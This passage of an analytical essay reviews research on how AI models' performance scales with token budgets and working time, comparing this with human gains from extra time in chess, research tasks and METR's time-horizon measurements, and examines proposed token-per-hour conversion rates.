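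Feedback does not fully explain why larger budgets help more on some tasks than on others. Models can run code on SWE-Bench Pro, yet doubling an already large budget hardly helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, models received no feedback but still gained 8.3 points when the budget rose from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Extra tokens are more likely to make little difference when there is no feedback, but the details of the task matter too.

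Human examinations also differ in how much feedback they give during the work. A candidate writing an essay learns nothing about its quality until the end, whereas a programmer can run the tests after every change, so three extra hours would help them by different amounts. A comparison of people with models would therefore have to give both the same feedback as they work, or it would measure the value of feedback as well as time.

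### One long attempt or many short ones

A fixed token budget allows one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run that used the whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
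| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, ten fresh attempts work better than one long run, even at small budgets. On the other three, an attempt has to build up work in files or programs, so splitting the budget too early leaves ten unfinished attempts. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

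Grading errors inflate the large gain on HealthBench. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 when McFadyen and colleagues compared it with two stronger graders. Choosing the best of ten scores favours replies that were graded too high, so the errors don't cancel out, as McFadyen and colleagues argue they do, the way they would in an average. A reply needed 0.38 to count as solved. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a reply with a true score of 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such replies would pass about 92% of the time. The real inflation is smaller because the errors partly depend on the question and repeat across attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the sample, so the gain there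 is much more reliable.

A longer run is like one person with more time, who keeps their notes and remembers which ideas failed. Ten separate runs are like ten people who each get a tenth of that time and work alone, with the group getting full marks if any of them succeeds. Even this comparison overstates how much the runs differ in what they know, because they all come from the same training and share its gaps. They are closer to one person who starts again ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

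Both arrangements can raise a score, but only the first is evidence about the returns claim as people usually understand it. The second also requires a way to recognise the right answer. A program can check a mathematical proof, but someone still has to choose among ten replies to a medical question. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an imperfect scoring program can make results worse as the number of candidates grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the program rates highly.

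Hariri and colleagues also describe an intermediate procedure, in which a program scores unfinished attempts, drops the poor ones and uses the remaining budget on the promising ones, much as a research supervisor might read early drafts and reassign people. The three procedures can use the same number of tokens but fail for different reasons. In a single run, for instance, the model can correct an early misunderstanding only by revising its own earlier work. Hariri and colleagues therefore object to treating tokens as interchangeable regardless of how they are used.

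Agents can also work together, more like a human team. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on long tasks such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

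The best score depends on the average, the spread around it and the number of attempts. Suppose single agents score 40 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the scores follow a bell curve. The best of 100 will score about 65. If collaboration raises the average for a team of ten to 60 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten teams will score about 72. A single team of 100 might average 68, but it produces only one result, so there is no better one to pick. Picking the best result again requires a program that can score every attempt reliably.

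### Skipping the long chain of thought

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) appeared to show that reasoning models hardly need to think at all. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model normally writes a long exploratory passage and then a final solution. The researchers filled in this passage themselves with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so the model went straight to its solution.

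With about 700 tokens per attempt, the shortened version solved 51.3% of AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, and the ordinary version solved 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, the ordinary version did better on most benchmarks when each had one attempt, but the shortened version did better when each had two or more. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the shortened version matched the ordinary one with less than a third of the tokens, even with a single attempt.

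The comparison at 700 tokens puts the ordinary version at a disadvantage, because the software interrupted its exploration at the limit and made it answer. The shortened version still wrote out its solution step by step, so only the long search was removed from the chain of thought. The experiment shows that several brief solutions can be a better use of tokens than one long search, provided there is a good way to choose among them.

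Ma and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on closed commercial models because they had no way to fill in those models' reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) provides a partial check by switching off extended thinking on questions from the American law-school admission test. On the larger of its two question sets, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. Without extended thinking, Claude made about twice as many mistakes and GPT-5 nearly four times as many. Claude's whole loss was in logical reasoning, with almost no change in reading comprehension.

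The LSAT experiment allowed one attempt per question, a setting in which Ma and colleagues also usually found an advantage for longer thinking. It does not test whether many short attempts would close that gap. The closest evidence from newer models is the FrontierMath result, where splitting the token budget across attempts became less useful as models improved. However, those runs all used extended thinking, so they test whether starting again helps, but not whether repeated attempts could replace extended thinking.

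### When longer thinking makes results worse

A person who has solved an easy problem can usually stop without losing marks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where models do worse as they write more. One prompt describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it was asked to reason more. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

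Models also made errors when a question's wording was familiar. The researchers wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes, such as one that gives the probability of a shared birthday "in a room of n people" and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the paradox and attempted the complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most clearly for o3, probably because the additions made the paradox harder to recognise.

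In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 relied less on them and more on sleep and stress. Longer reasoning was harmful when models had only their own guesses about which facts mattered, but it no longer harmed eight of the nine models once they were given some students' actual grades as examples.

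Gema and colleagues distinguish between reasoning lengths they requested and lengths the models chose. Performance often declined more with length when the models chose it. On logic puzzles, the longest of five answers to the same question tended to be the worst, whereas requesting more reasoning gave mixed results. Only the results for requested lengths show the effect of a larger budget, and the models did not follow those requests exactly.

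Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that extra tokens can be harmful, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Someone told to think very hard about two pieces of fruit might also begin to suspect a trick, and the study did not test people, so it does not establish that models differ from them.

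Performance can also decline with larger budgets on more practical tasks. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave a web-browsing agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro different fixed budgets for thinking. It completed 24.3% of tasks with 256 tokens and 32.5% with 8,192, but only about 26% with 16,384. When the model chose how much to think, it completed 32.1%. The drop from the peak is about 11 of the 165 tasks, averaged over three repetitions, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

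*When More Thinking Hurts* found a smaller decline on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then slipped to 53.1% at 16,000. At the largest budget, the model changed right answers to wrong ones 2.8 times as often as it did the reverse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that when software repeatedly stops a model from finishing, accuracy rises at first, but then the text becomes repetitive and accuracy drops.

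In later experiments, accuracy more often levels off than collapses. *FutureSim* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 at five effort settings on a test of forecasting world events. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting, and the highest brought no further gain. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) stopped six models at successive points in their reasoning and sampled their answers. The models continued well past their most accurate point, but most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. For these models, overthinking mainly wasted tokens and, to a lesser extent, lost correct answers.

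### Why a curve goes flat

If performance stays flat as the token budget grows, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, the task may provide no useful feedback along the way, or the test may prevent the model from using its tokens. These explanations have different implications for the returns claim, and researchers can distinguish them by changing one thing at a time.

Researchers can test whether the model is the cause of a plateau by running another model under the same rules. On FrontierMath, later models kept improving at budgets where the oldest two had stopped, so the tasks and rules did allow further gains. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar plateau in small models that operate a computer from screenshots. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 barely increased their success. Fewer runs ran out of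 steps, but more ended with the model wrongly declaring that it had finished. A person who made the same mistake would also gain little from extra time.

Comparisons between models can mislead if they don't also vary each model's token budget. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plotted 19 models by accuracy and average compute and concluded that more compute cannot help a model solve a problem beyond its ability. But each model appears at only one setting, so the chart cannot show how any of them would have performed with more tokens.

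The effect of missing feedback is easier to isolate, because a researcher can tell a model whether its answer is correct and change nothing else. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback more than doubled the benefit of resubmitting. The models could evidently find more correct answers than they did without feedback, so a flat curve in the original condition would have understated their ability.

The protocol's limits include the number of submissions, how the software handles long records, and the rule that ends a run. Lee and Choi's agents succeeded on about 18% of tasks when they could see only the current screen and on more than 25% when they could also see the previous one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) prompted agents to continue whenever they tried to stop. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. Some lost answers they had earlier got right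 as the record of their work grew. Better summaries might have prevented some of those losses, just as a person works better from tidy notes than from a full transcript.

The plateau on HealthBench is the hardest to explain. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and newer models scored barely higher than older ones. Telling the models their scores made no clear difference. A weakness in one model or a simple lack of feedback is therefore an unlikely cause. Medicine itself is not the obstacle either, because *Medmarks* (2026) found that higher effort settings improved OpenAI's two open models on nearly all of its medical datasets. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked knowledge, the grader could not recognise better replies, or the set-up did not suit the task.

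The rule for ending runs makes the flat part of the HealthBench curve weaker evidence than its length suggests. Without feedback, every run ended because the model had repeated its answer, and none used its full budget of 10 million tokens. With feedback, 0.5% of runs did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the models would have done using the full budget.

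## What extra hours do for people and for agents

The returns claim compares how much people improve with more time to how much models improve with more tokens, but token-budget experiments measure only the models. Psychologists have studied the effect of extra time on people for decades, though mostly for decisions that take seconds. There is much less evidence about hours and days, and little of it tests people and models on the same tasks.

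### Why extra seconds help and then stop helping

People make more mistakes when they hurry and take longer when they try to be accurate. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* reports that it also appears in rats, bees and slime mould. *The samplr package* summarises research showing that people slow down when instructions or rewards favour accuracy, and often become less accurate when experimenters stress speed or limit their time.

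Sequential-sampling models are the standard explanation of how people trade speed for accuracy. In these models, someone choosing between two answers collects small, noisy pieces of evidence for each and adds them up. When the total for one answer reaches a threshold, the person chooses it. A higher threshold makes people slower but less often wrong. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* explains that if a deadline comes first, the person picks whichever answer is ahead.

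A simple version shows how much each extra second is worth. Suppose the evidence for the right answer grows by v per second on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of σ after one second. After t seconds the total has a mean of vt and a standard deviation of σ√t. Someone who keeps collecting evidence until a deadline at t will then be right with probability

P(t) = Φ((v/σ)√t),

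where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If v/σ is 0.5, the results are:

| Deadline | Chance of a right answer | Points gained per extra second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 69% | |
| 4 seconds | 84% | 5.0 |
| 9 seconds | 93% | 1.8 |
| 16 seconds | 98% | 0.6 |
| 25 seconds | 99% | 0.2 |

In this version, extra time never lowers overall accuracy, but it soon adds almost nothing. If the evidence pointed the wrong way on one question in ten, overall accuracy would level off at 90%, and a longer deadline would make a wrong answer more likely on those misleading questions. People can therefore show both patterns researchers see in models, a plateau and, on some questions, a decline.

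These theories describe quick choices between given answers. They explain much less about writing a proof or a program, where most of the work is coming up with a good answer.

### Why slow answers do not show that time helped

The same theories explain why it is hard to learn the value of time by watching how long people take. If two people are equally able, the one who sets a higher threshold will be slower and right more often. But when one person answers an easy question and a hard one with the same threshold, the hard one takes longer and the answer is more likely to be wrong. A researcher who pooled many people and questions could therefore find that slow answers were better, worse or no different, even if an extra second would have helped every time.

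Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that the people who took longest on the Wason selection task were somewhat more accurate than the rest, mainly when the rule described a realistic situation instead of letters and numbers. In the version with letters and numbers, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, but many people pick D and 3.

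Those people chose how long to take. They may have been trying harder, or they may have studied logic before. Lampinen and colleagues cite research linking mathematical education to better results on this task. Making a quick responder wait another minute wouldn't change their effort or their training. As with Wang's ARC puzzles, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people two minutes or ten to test whether the extra time itself helps.

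Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, cite five studies that compare the moves chess players make with more and less time. They conclude from these studies that both experts and novices tend to choose better moves when they have more time. This supports the analogy's assumption that extra thinking time helps people. To compare the effect with a token curve, we would also need to know how much the moves improve each time thinking time doubles.

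### How chess players divide their time

The new work by Russek and colleagues asks where players spend their time. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to estimate what further thought was worth. A very shallow search gave the move that a player might choose without thinking, and a deep search gave the best move. The benefit of computation is the difference in the player's chance of winning after each move:

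benefit = U(best move) − U(move chosen without thinking),

where the deep search supplies both values of U. If the shallow choice left a player with a 45% chance of winning and the best move with a 75% chance, the benefit would be 0.30. If both searches chose the same move, it would be zero.

Players thought longer where the benefit was larger, at all 11 of the site's standard time settings. When each player had 60 seconds for the whole game, they spent about 0.67 seconds longer on a position with a benefit of 0.4 than on one with no benefit. With 600 seconds, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit somewhat more closely, and this was still true when the researchers replaced the shallow search with a model trained to imitate weaker players.

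Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so the group also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer over uncertain positions even when the deep search ended up confirming the obvious move.

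The study measures how players allocate thinking time, so it doesn't show how much they gained from it. Stockfish's deep search may find a winning move that a player would miss even after an hour. But the results suggest why people get diminishing returns from extra time. If players under time pressure give up the least useful thinking first, they lose less than half the benefit of thinking when their time is halved.

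The results are also a problem for the conversion claim. When players had ten times as long on the clock, the extra time they spent on a valuable position was ten times as long. Human time on a problem therefore depends partly on the time limit. If a model used the same number of tokens on that position under both time limits, the number of tokens per extra second of human thought would differ by a factor of ten.

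### What days add that minutes do not

A chess player has all the information they need on the board, but someone who works on a problem for a week can also obtain new information. They can run an experiment and see it fail, ask a colleague, or learn a technique that makes every later hour more productive. They can also stop when tired and come back rested.

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes engineering and research as two feedback loops. In the fast loop, people test and correct their own work, and in the slower one they learn from reviewers, clients or real use whether it is any good. A few minutes is enough time for some rounds of the fast loop, but usually not for even one round of the slow loop.

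The returns to human work over days therefore need not follow the same curve as the returns to thinking over seconds. In the simple model above, evidence arrives at a constant average rate. But a useful experiment or a conversation with an expert can raise that rate, so a day's work may achieve more than the previous day's. Some projects also stall for a week because nobody has a good idea or a machine is busy.

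Agents have partial substitutes for these advantages. They can save notes and programs in files, run experiments, and use a test program in place of a reviewer. They also don't need sleep. But the agents in these studies do not update their parameters during a task, so whatever they learn has to fit in their context window or in saved files.

### People and agents on the same research problems

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, tested people and agents on the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research under several time limits. The problems include speeding up a training program and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large one. Wijk and colleagues compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by agents built on the leading models of the time.

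| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the people |
| 8 hours | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

People gained more from extra time than agents did, and METR cites this study when it draws agents' score curves as flattening sooner than people's. The 32 hours in the last comparison are a total over separate attempts. For people, that means four experts worked eight hours each and only the best result counted. Going from 8 to 32 hours therefore shows the value of having more experts to choose from, and only the change from 2 to 8 hours shows what one person does with more time.

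The agents' early lead may also have less to do with thinking than it appears. An agent can read a codebase and write a first solution within minutes, while a person may spend much of the first two hours learning how the code works. The person then has most of the day left to improve on a first solution.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives later results for five of the seven problems, leaving out two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five and about the same on the rest. Its overall score was still substantially below the level at which the company would examine whether the model could automate its researchers' work.

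That test also used 32 hours in total, split into 16 two-hour attempts. It measures how good the best of many short attempts is, and the agent could never spend a second day on its earlier work. The result is from November 2025, and developers have released much stronger agents since. Experiments from 2026 have let agents work without interruption for much longer.

### Longer runs in 2026

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, formal mathematics and office work, which take experts an estimated 57 hours on average. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, in three separate runs. The agents could submit work at any time and learn how it scored, and the researchers tracked the best score so far:

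| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

All five were still improving after 12 hours, but they had earned roughly 70% to 76% of their final scores in the first two. For four of the five, doubling the time from four hours to eight added less than doubling it from two to four. Averaged over all the tasks, the curves closely follow the formula

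S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢₔ/t)^β).

Here Sₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, tₘᵢₔ is the time at which it reaches half that score, and β sets how steeply it rises. The fit is extremely close, but other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well. Progress on a single task is much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

This formula makes the returns claim exact. If people's scores followed a curve of the same form, the agent's curve would be a stretched copy of it only if both had the same ceiling Sₘₐₓ and steepness β. The ratio of their tₘᵢₔ values would then convert human hours into agent hours at every score. *EdgeBench* reports how long the tasks take experts but not how experts' scores rise as they work, so its data cannot show whether the two curves match.

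A rising best score can also be luck, since an agent that works for longer gets more chances to find a good solution. To test this, the group gave Claude Opus 4.8 one continuous 12-hour run on each of 17 tasks and compared it with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the shorter runs averaged 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned earlier in the run. A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, the agent scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours.

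In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models. Their benchmark has 25 tasks that involve making the software behind AI systems run faster or use less memory, with limits of 12 or 24 hours. On six of the tasks, they compared one full-length run by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total time on the graphics chips. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons.

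If each comparison were a coin toss, one side would win at least nine of 12 about 7% of the time, so the overall count is only moderate evidence. The differences between types of task are more informative:

| Type of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|
| A single operation | 102.6% |
| A component with several interacting parts | 96.9% |
| A complete training or serving system | 77.3% |

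One long run did better than short runs in all four comparisons on complete systems. In a large system, one improvement often exposes the next bottleneck, and an agent that starts again has to rediscover that improvement before it can work on the bottleneck. The better choice also depended on the model. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

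Across the benchmark, 135 of 150 runs improved in the second half of their time. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without improving. Someone who stopped those runs at the plateau would have underestimated what the agents could do.

The agents often needed help to use the time, so the software prompted them to continue when they tried to finish early. In three runs that Hu and colleagues examined, agents announced that they were done and then improved their scores by 7%, 14% and 25%. An employee who stops too early also benefits when a manager asks for another look, so a fair comparison would have to give both people and agents such prompts.

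### When more time triples the score

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. An agent has to write a new training exercise for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The exercise counts only if it is original, has no serious defects, and tests the same habits of work as an existing one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro must also solve it in one to four of six attempts.

The best agent, Kimi K3, averaged 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Its score rose on all three sets of tasks: from 0.31 to 0.56 on business workflows, from 0.06 to 0.44 on command-line work and from 0.18 to 0.62 on scientific computing.

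The agent usually failed at 45 minutes because its exercises were too easy or too hard. It could not fix this by reasoning alone because, as Luo and colleagues explain, the only way to find out how hard an exercise is for the model is to run the model on it. The agent then has to adjust the exercise and try again. More time allows more of these trials, which is close to what an extra day gives a human researcher and different from writing a longer chain of thought about the same question.

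The cost of each usable exercise barely changed, however, rising from $11.88 to $12.62. The longer sessions took 139 minutes on average, about three times as long as the short ones, and produced a usable exercise about 60% of the time instead of 19%. Three short sessions would yield about 0.56 usable exercises on average, nearly as many as one long session. The long session therefore has little advantage for someone who wants many exercises, but it is better for someone who needs one particular exercise, because three independent short sessions would produce at least one usable version only about 46% of the time.

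The tripled score is therefore weaker evidence of learning within a run than the comparisons with restarts in the other two studies. But it does show that a short time limit can badly understate an agent's ability when the work depends on experiments. A person given 45 minutes to do the same job would presumably also struggle, but the study did not test people.

These three studies don't overturn RE-Bench's finding that people gain more than agents from long time limits, because none of them measured how human performance changes with time. They do weaken one explanation for it, that agents cannot build on their own work for more than a couple of hours. METR itself noted that the difference between the human and agent curves could change.

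### When tools take time

All of these experiments measure an agent's effort in hours, and hours are a poor guide to tokens once an agent uses tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for a task with N steps as

total time = Σ (writing time at step i) + Σ (tool time at step i), for i = 1 to N.

If a model only writes, the second sum is zero, and doubling its time roughly doubles its tokens. Suppose instead that an agent writes 2,000 tokens at each step, which takes 20 seconds, and then runs a program. If the program finishes at once, the agent completes 180 steps in an hour and writes 360,000 tokens. If the program takes ten minutes, the agent starts only six steps in an hour and writes 12,000 tokens, a thirtieth as many.

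The delay can also change which model does best. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3 models of six sizes play four text adventure games, with a delay of about 0, 2, 10 or 50 seconds added to each move. With no delay, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models at one game when the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best at all four games because it chose better moves. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay.

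People wait for programs too. A researcher who starts a ten-minute experiment may spend the time planning the next one, reading email or doing nothing, and a record of working hours usually counts all of it. Two jobs that each take a person an hour could therefore need very different numbers of tokens if one is mostly writing and the other mostly waiting. This would be a problem for the conversion claim even if people and models thought in exactly the same way.

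An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. *BixBench3* (2026) describes SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large software projects in which agents get 2 to 10 hours for work that would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

Models also adjust to time limits less well than people do. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and 75% of the time they normally took to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each finished only a third of AIME problems within the limit, and GPT-5.1 used the timer on just 40% of the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained to manage its time finished 53%. The chess players, by contrast, scaled their thinking closely to the time available, though most had probably practised with a clock for years. Some of the drop in a model's performance under a short limit may therefore come from poor planning, which training could improve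 without speeding up its reasoning.

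## How many tokens stand for an hour of human work

Tokens are a more promising unit to convert into human hours than an agent's running time, which depends heavily on its tools and hardware. The conversion claim is that one stable rate holds across tasks and models. Testing it on long tasks requires knowing how long each task takes a person and how many tokens a model needs. The best-known human times come from METR, which collected them to estimate models' time horizons.

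### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task and that a program checks whether they succeeded.

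The human task time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. Failed attempts are excluded, so someone who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the figure.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the basic version of the curve is

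ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, where log₂ t = α/β. If α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes, the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, and the model would succeed on about 24% of 8-hour tasks.

These horizons measure task difficulty in human time, not how long an agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go.

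A horizon also doesn't measure how long someone can leave an agent alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half of all two-hour tasks, and METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Yet an agent with a horizon of only one hour could work unattended for days on a thousand separate one-hour problems. METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be divided among many people or agents. The tasks it counts as long are hard to divide this way, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

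### How firm the human hours are

Errors in the human times would make the rate uncertain even if the token counts were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements of human time for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only five.

The number of tokens per hour also depends on whose time is measured. METR's professionals come to each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. If an experienced employee would need half as long, the same token count would mean twice as many tokens per hour of that employee's work. The method of averaging matters less, since using the ordinary mean would raise the average task's time estimate by about 25%. Treating failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise some estimates further.

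The horizons are imprecise because there are so few long tasks. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding tasks narrowed the interval, but METR still considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

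Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. On this curve, difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

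METR's largest caveat is that horizons vary with the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of about 2.4 to 6 minutes in computer use. METR attributes the difference partly to poor perception, which a larger token budget wouldn't necessarily fix.

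That comparison dates from 2025, and agents have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while working for roughly 40 minutes per task. The score shows that current agents can sustain this kind of work, but the 40 minutes is the agent's time, so we can't use it to update the ratio between the two horizons.

On some sets of tasks, human effort hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. METR cites OpenAI's finding that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours, and METR's researcher writes that the reason for the result is still unclear.

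### The fewest tokens that solve a task

AISI has compared tokens with human task time most directly. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own small hacking exercises. For each one, it took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded, drawing on 20 models for METR's tasks and 11 for its own. The results roughly follow a power law,

fewest tokens = a·tᵇ,

where t is human task time and b, the exponent, is about 0.7 to 1.0. As with the response times on short problems, the conversion rate is then a·tᵇ⁻¹, which is constant only if b is 1. If b is 0.7, a 40-hour task costs about a tenth as many tokens per hour as a one-minute task.

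Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task removes much of the waste in individual runs. AISI therefore interprets the trend as the minimum number of tokens needed to do the work each task requires. It adds that the variation around the trend is significant and that the minimum may change as models improve.

AISI also gives rounded figures, which imply a much steeper rise. It estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The two middle columns of the table are calculated for an hour-long task that uses 1 million tokens and a 40-hour working week.

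| Human task time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | AISI's rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 57,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens | Thousands |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million | Millions |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million | Billions |

Human time grows 60-fold from a minute to an hour. If tokens grow 1,000-fold over the same range, they scale as human time raised to the power log 1,000 / log 60, or about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the same growth in tokens gives an exponent of about 1.9. Taken literally, 1,000 tokens for a minute, 1 million for an hour and 1 billion for a week would mean that the number of tokens per hour of human work rises from 60,000 for the one-minute task to 25 million for the week-long task.

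"Thousands" could also mean hundreds of thousands, which leaves some room to reconcile the figures. With an exponent of 1, a week's work would use a billion tokens if a one-minute task used about 417,000. With an exponent of 0.7, the week would use only about 230 times as many tokens as the minute, so even a million tokens for the minute would give only about 230 million for the week.

One of AISI's own results fits the lower exponents better. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. At 25 million tokens an hour, it would need 500 million tokens. But models completed it within a limit of 100 million, and the smallest budget that was enough was about 30 million.

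The rounded figures may describe how many tokens agents typically use, whereas the fitted exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens. The figure for a week may also come from much larger projects than those in the two collections. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. The fitted exponent is the better guide within the range of the data, but neither it nor the rounded figures support a precise rate for a week's work.

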